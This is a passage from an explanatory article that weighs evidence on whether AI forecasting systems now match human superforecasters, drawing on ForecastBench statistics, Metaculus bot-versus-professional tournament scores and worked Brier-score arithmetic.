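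Systems that are statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters could still be slightly more or less accurate than they are. The institute calculated a p-value of 0.41 for Cassi's system, which means that luck would often produce a gap as large as the one observed even if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. The p-values for the xAI and Google DeepMind systems were between 0.14 and 0.16.

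The institute acknowledged that its comparison with the 2024 forecasts becomes less reliable over time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. In November, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) still cited the July result as evidence that AI equals or beats top human forecasters on traditional questions.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* replied that superforecasters normally discuss questions and update their forecasts, whereas those in the 2024 exercise worked largely alone. It cited randomised trials in which teams consistently beat individuals. But the comparison also puts AI at a disadvantage. A reader pointed out under the Forecasting Research Institute's October announcement that it sets a single model against the median of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than any one member.

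The arithmetic is simplest for an average. If forecasters give probabilities pᵢ with an average of p̄, and the outcome y is 1 or 0, then

(p̄ − y)² = average of (pᵢ − y)² − variance of the pᵢ

Suppose three people give an event chances of 50%, 70% and 90%, and it happens. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, which average 0.117. Their average forecast of 70% scores 0.09. The difference of 0.027 is the variance of their forecasts, so averaging helps more when forecasters disagree more. Taking the median usually brings a similar benefit, though it doesn't follow this formula exactly. ForecastBench's standard is therefore harder to beat than the single superforecaster in Cowen's original question, but easier to beat than a team that confers.

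### Professionals against bots

Metaculus runs tournaments that address several of these objections. Its human professionals answer the same questions as the bots, at about the same time, and can see and discuss one another's forecasts. In the spring 2026 tournament, ten professionals competed against the ten best of 173 bots on 99 questions. Metaculus picked those ten bots by their results on other questions, to avoid choosing bots that had merely been lucky on the 99. The professionals had three days for each question, and the bots had 90 minutes.

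For a question that resolves "yes", the bots' score is

100 × ln(bot team's probability / professionals' probability)

A negative score means that the professionals did better. The last column of the table shows the probability that the bots would have given to an outcome if the professionals gave it 80% and the difference on that question equalled the average:

| Season | Bot team's average score | Clear win for professionals? | Bots' equivalent of 80% |
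|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes | 71% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No | 73% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes | 67% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes | 65% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No | 79% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No | Just under 80% |

When Silver repeated his estimate in July 2025, the bots on Metaculus had just had their worst season, and the trend across the first four results was away from parity. Those results alone gave good reason to side with Silver, while ForecastBench's steadier trend supported Cowen. Within a year, the gap on Metaculus had almost disappeared.

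The professionals scored better on 64% of the spring questions, but when the bots won, they often did so by larger margins. The 95% confidence interval for the average margin, from −4.87 to 2.37, includes zero. The bots did better than the professionals on questions that asked for a number and worse on the other kinds, though these samples were small.

Individual professionals kept their lead for longer. In spring, nine of the ten beat every bot. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that only four did so in summer. With 274 bots competing, luck probably contributed to the top bot's rank. Adding more bots to a team did not help, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

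In July, Good Judgment cited Metaculus as evidence that professionals beat AI "by a large margin" in every quarterly contest. The spring and summer results, published in September and December, do not support that argument.

Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, also changed his mind. In 2025 he wrote that the best models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. By August 2026 he considered AI agents close to human performance (de Neufville 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). At that time, AI agents held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to both people and AI.

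### Which estimate the evidence favours

Cowen's estimate has held up much better. If Metaculus professionals count as superforecasters, an AI was as good as one of them by summer 2026, about two years after he first asked the question. AI has also roughly matched a crowd of superforecasters on ForecastBench and a team of professionals on Metaculus. Those comparisons mostly used clearly worded questions that resolve fairly soon.

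Silver's estimate could still be right for other kinds of forecasting, such as answering conditional questions (for example, how would a change of government affect the chance of a stock market crash?). Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested these about a year earlier, AI did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. Experts he spoke to thought AI still trailed top superforecasters on conditional questions, but expected it to improve gradually.

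Superforecasters may also still be better than AI at answering questions for paying clients. Good Judgment has not found AI equal to superforecasters on its clients' questions, but it says its sample is small, and it has a commercial interest in the answer. It also cites a Financial Times test in which an AI system only matched the market's forecasts of US interest rate decisions, whereas superforecasters had consistently beaten the market. A week before the September 2025 decision, superforecasters were 100% sure of a rate cut and the market was a little over 90% sure. Rates were cut, but a forecast of 92% would have had a Brier score of 0.0064, where 0 is perfect, so a single decision like this is very weak evidence that superforecasters have better judgement.

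Silver is right about either kind of work only if AI remains behind until at least 2035. A gap today doesn't show that it will, since the bots on Metaculus closed a 20-point gap in less than a year. His estimate is easier to defend if "match" means consistently beating a competitive market, where other traders will also have AI. But neither the superforecasters nor any AI system clearly beat the market on ForecastBench.

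AI forecasts can also be useful before they match the best human forecasters. Alexander notes that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. A cheaper, slightly less accurate forecast may be worth having for a decision too small to justify that expense. But the user cannot check the forecast before the event, so its value depends on how well the system has done on similar questions.

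A good forecasting record on other subjects is a poor guide to how well a forecaster will predict AI progress. According to Alexander, both the best AI forecasters and the best human forecasters have underestimated it. In summer 2026, both gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and it solved one in September.
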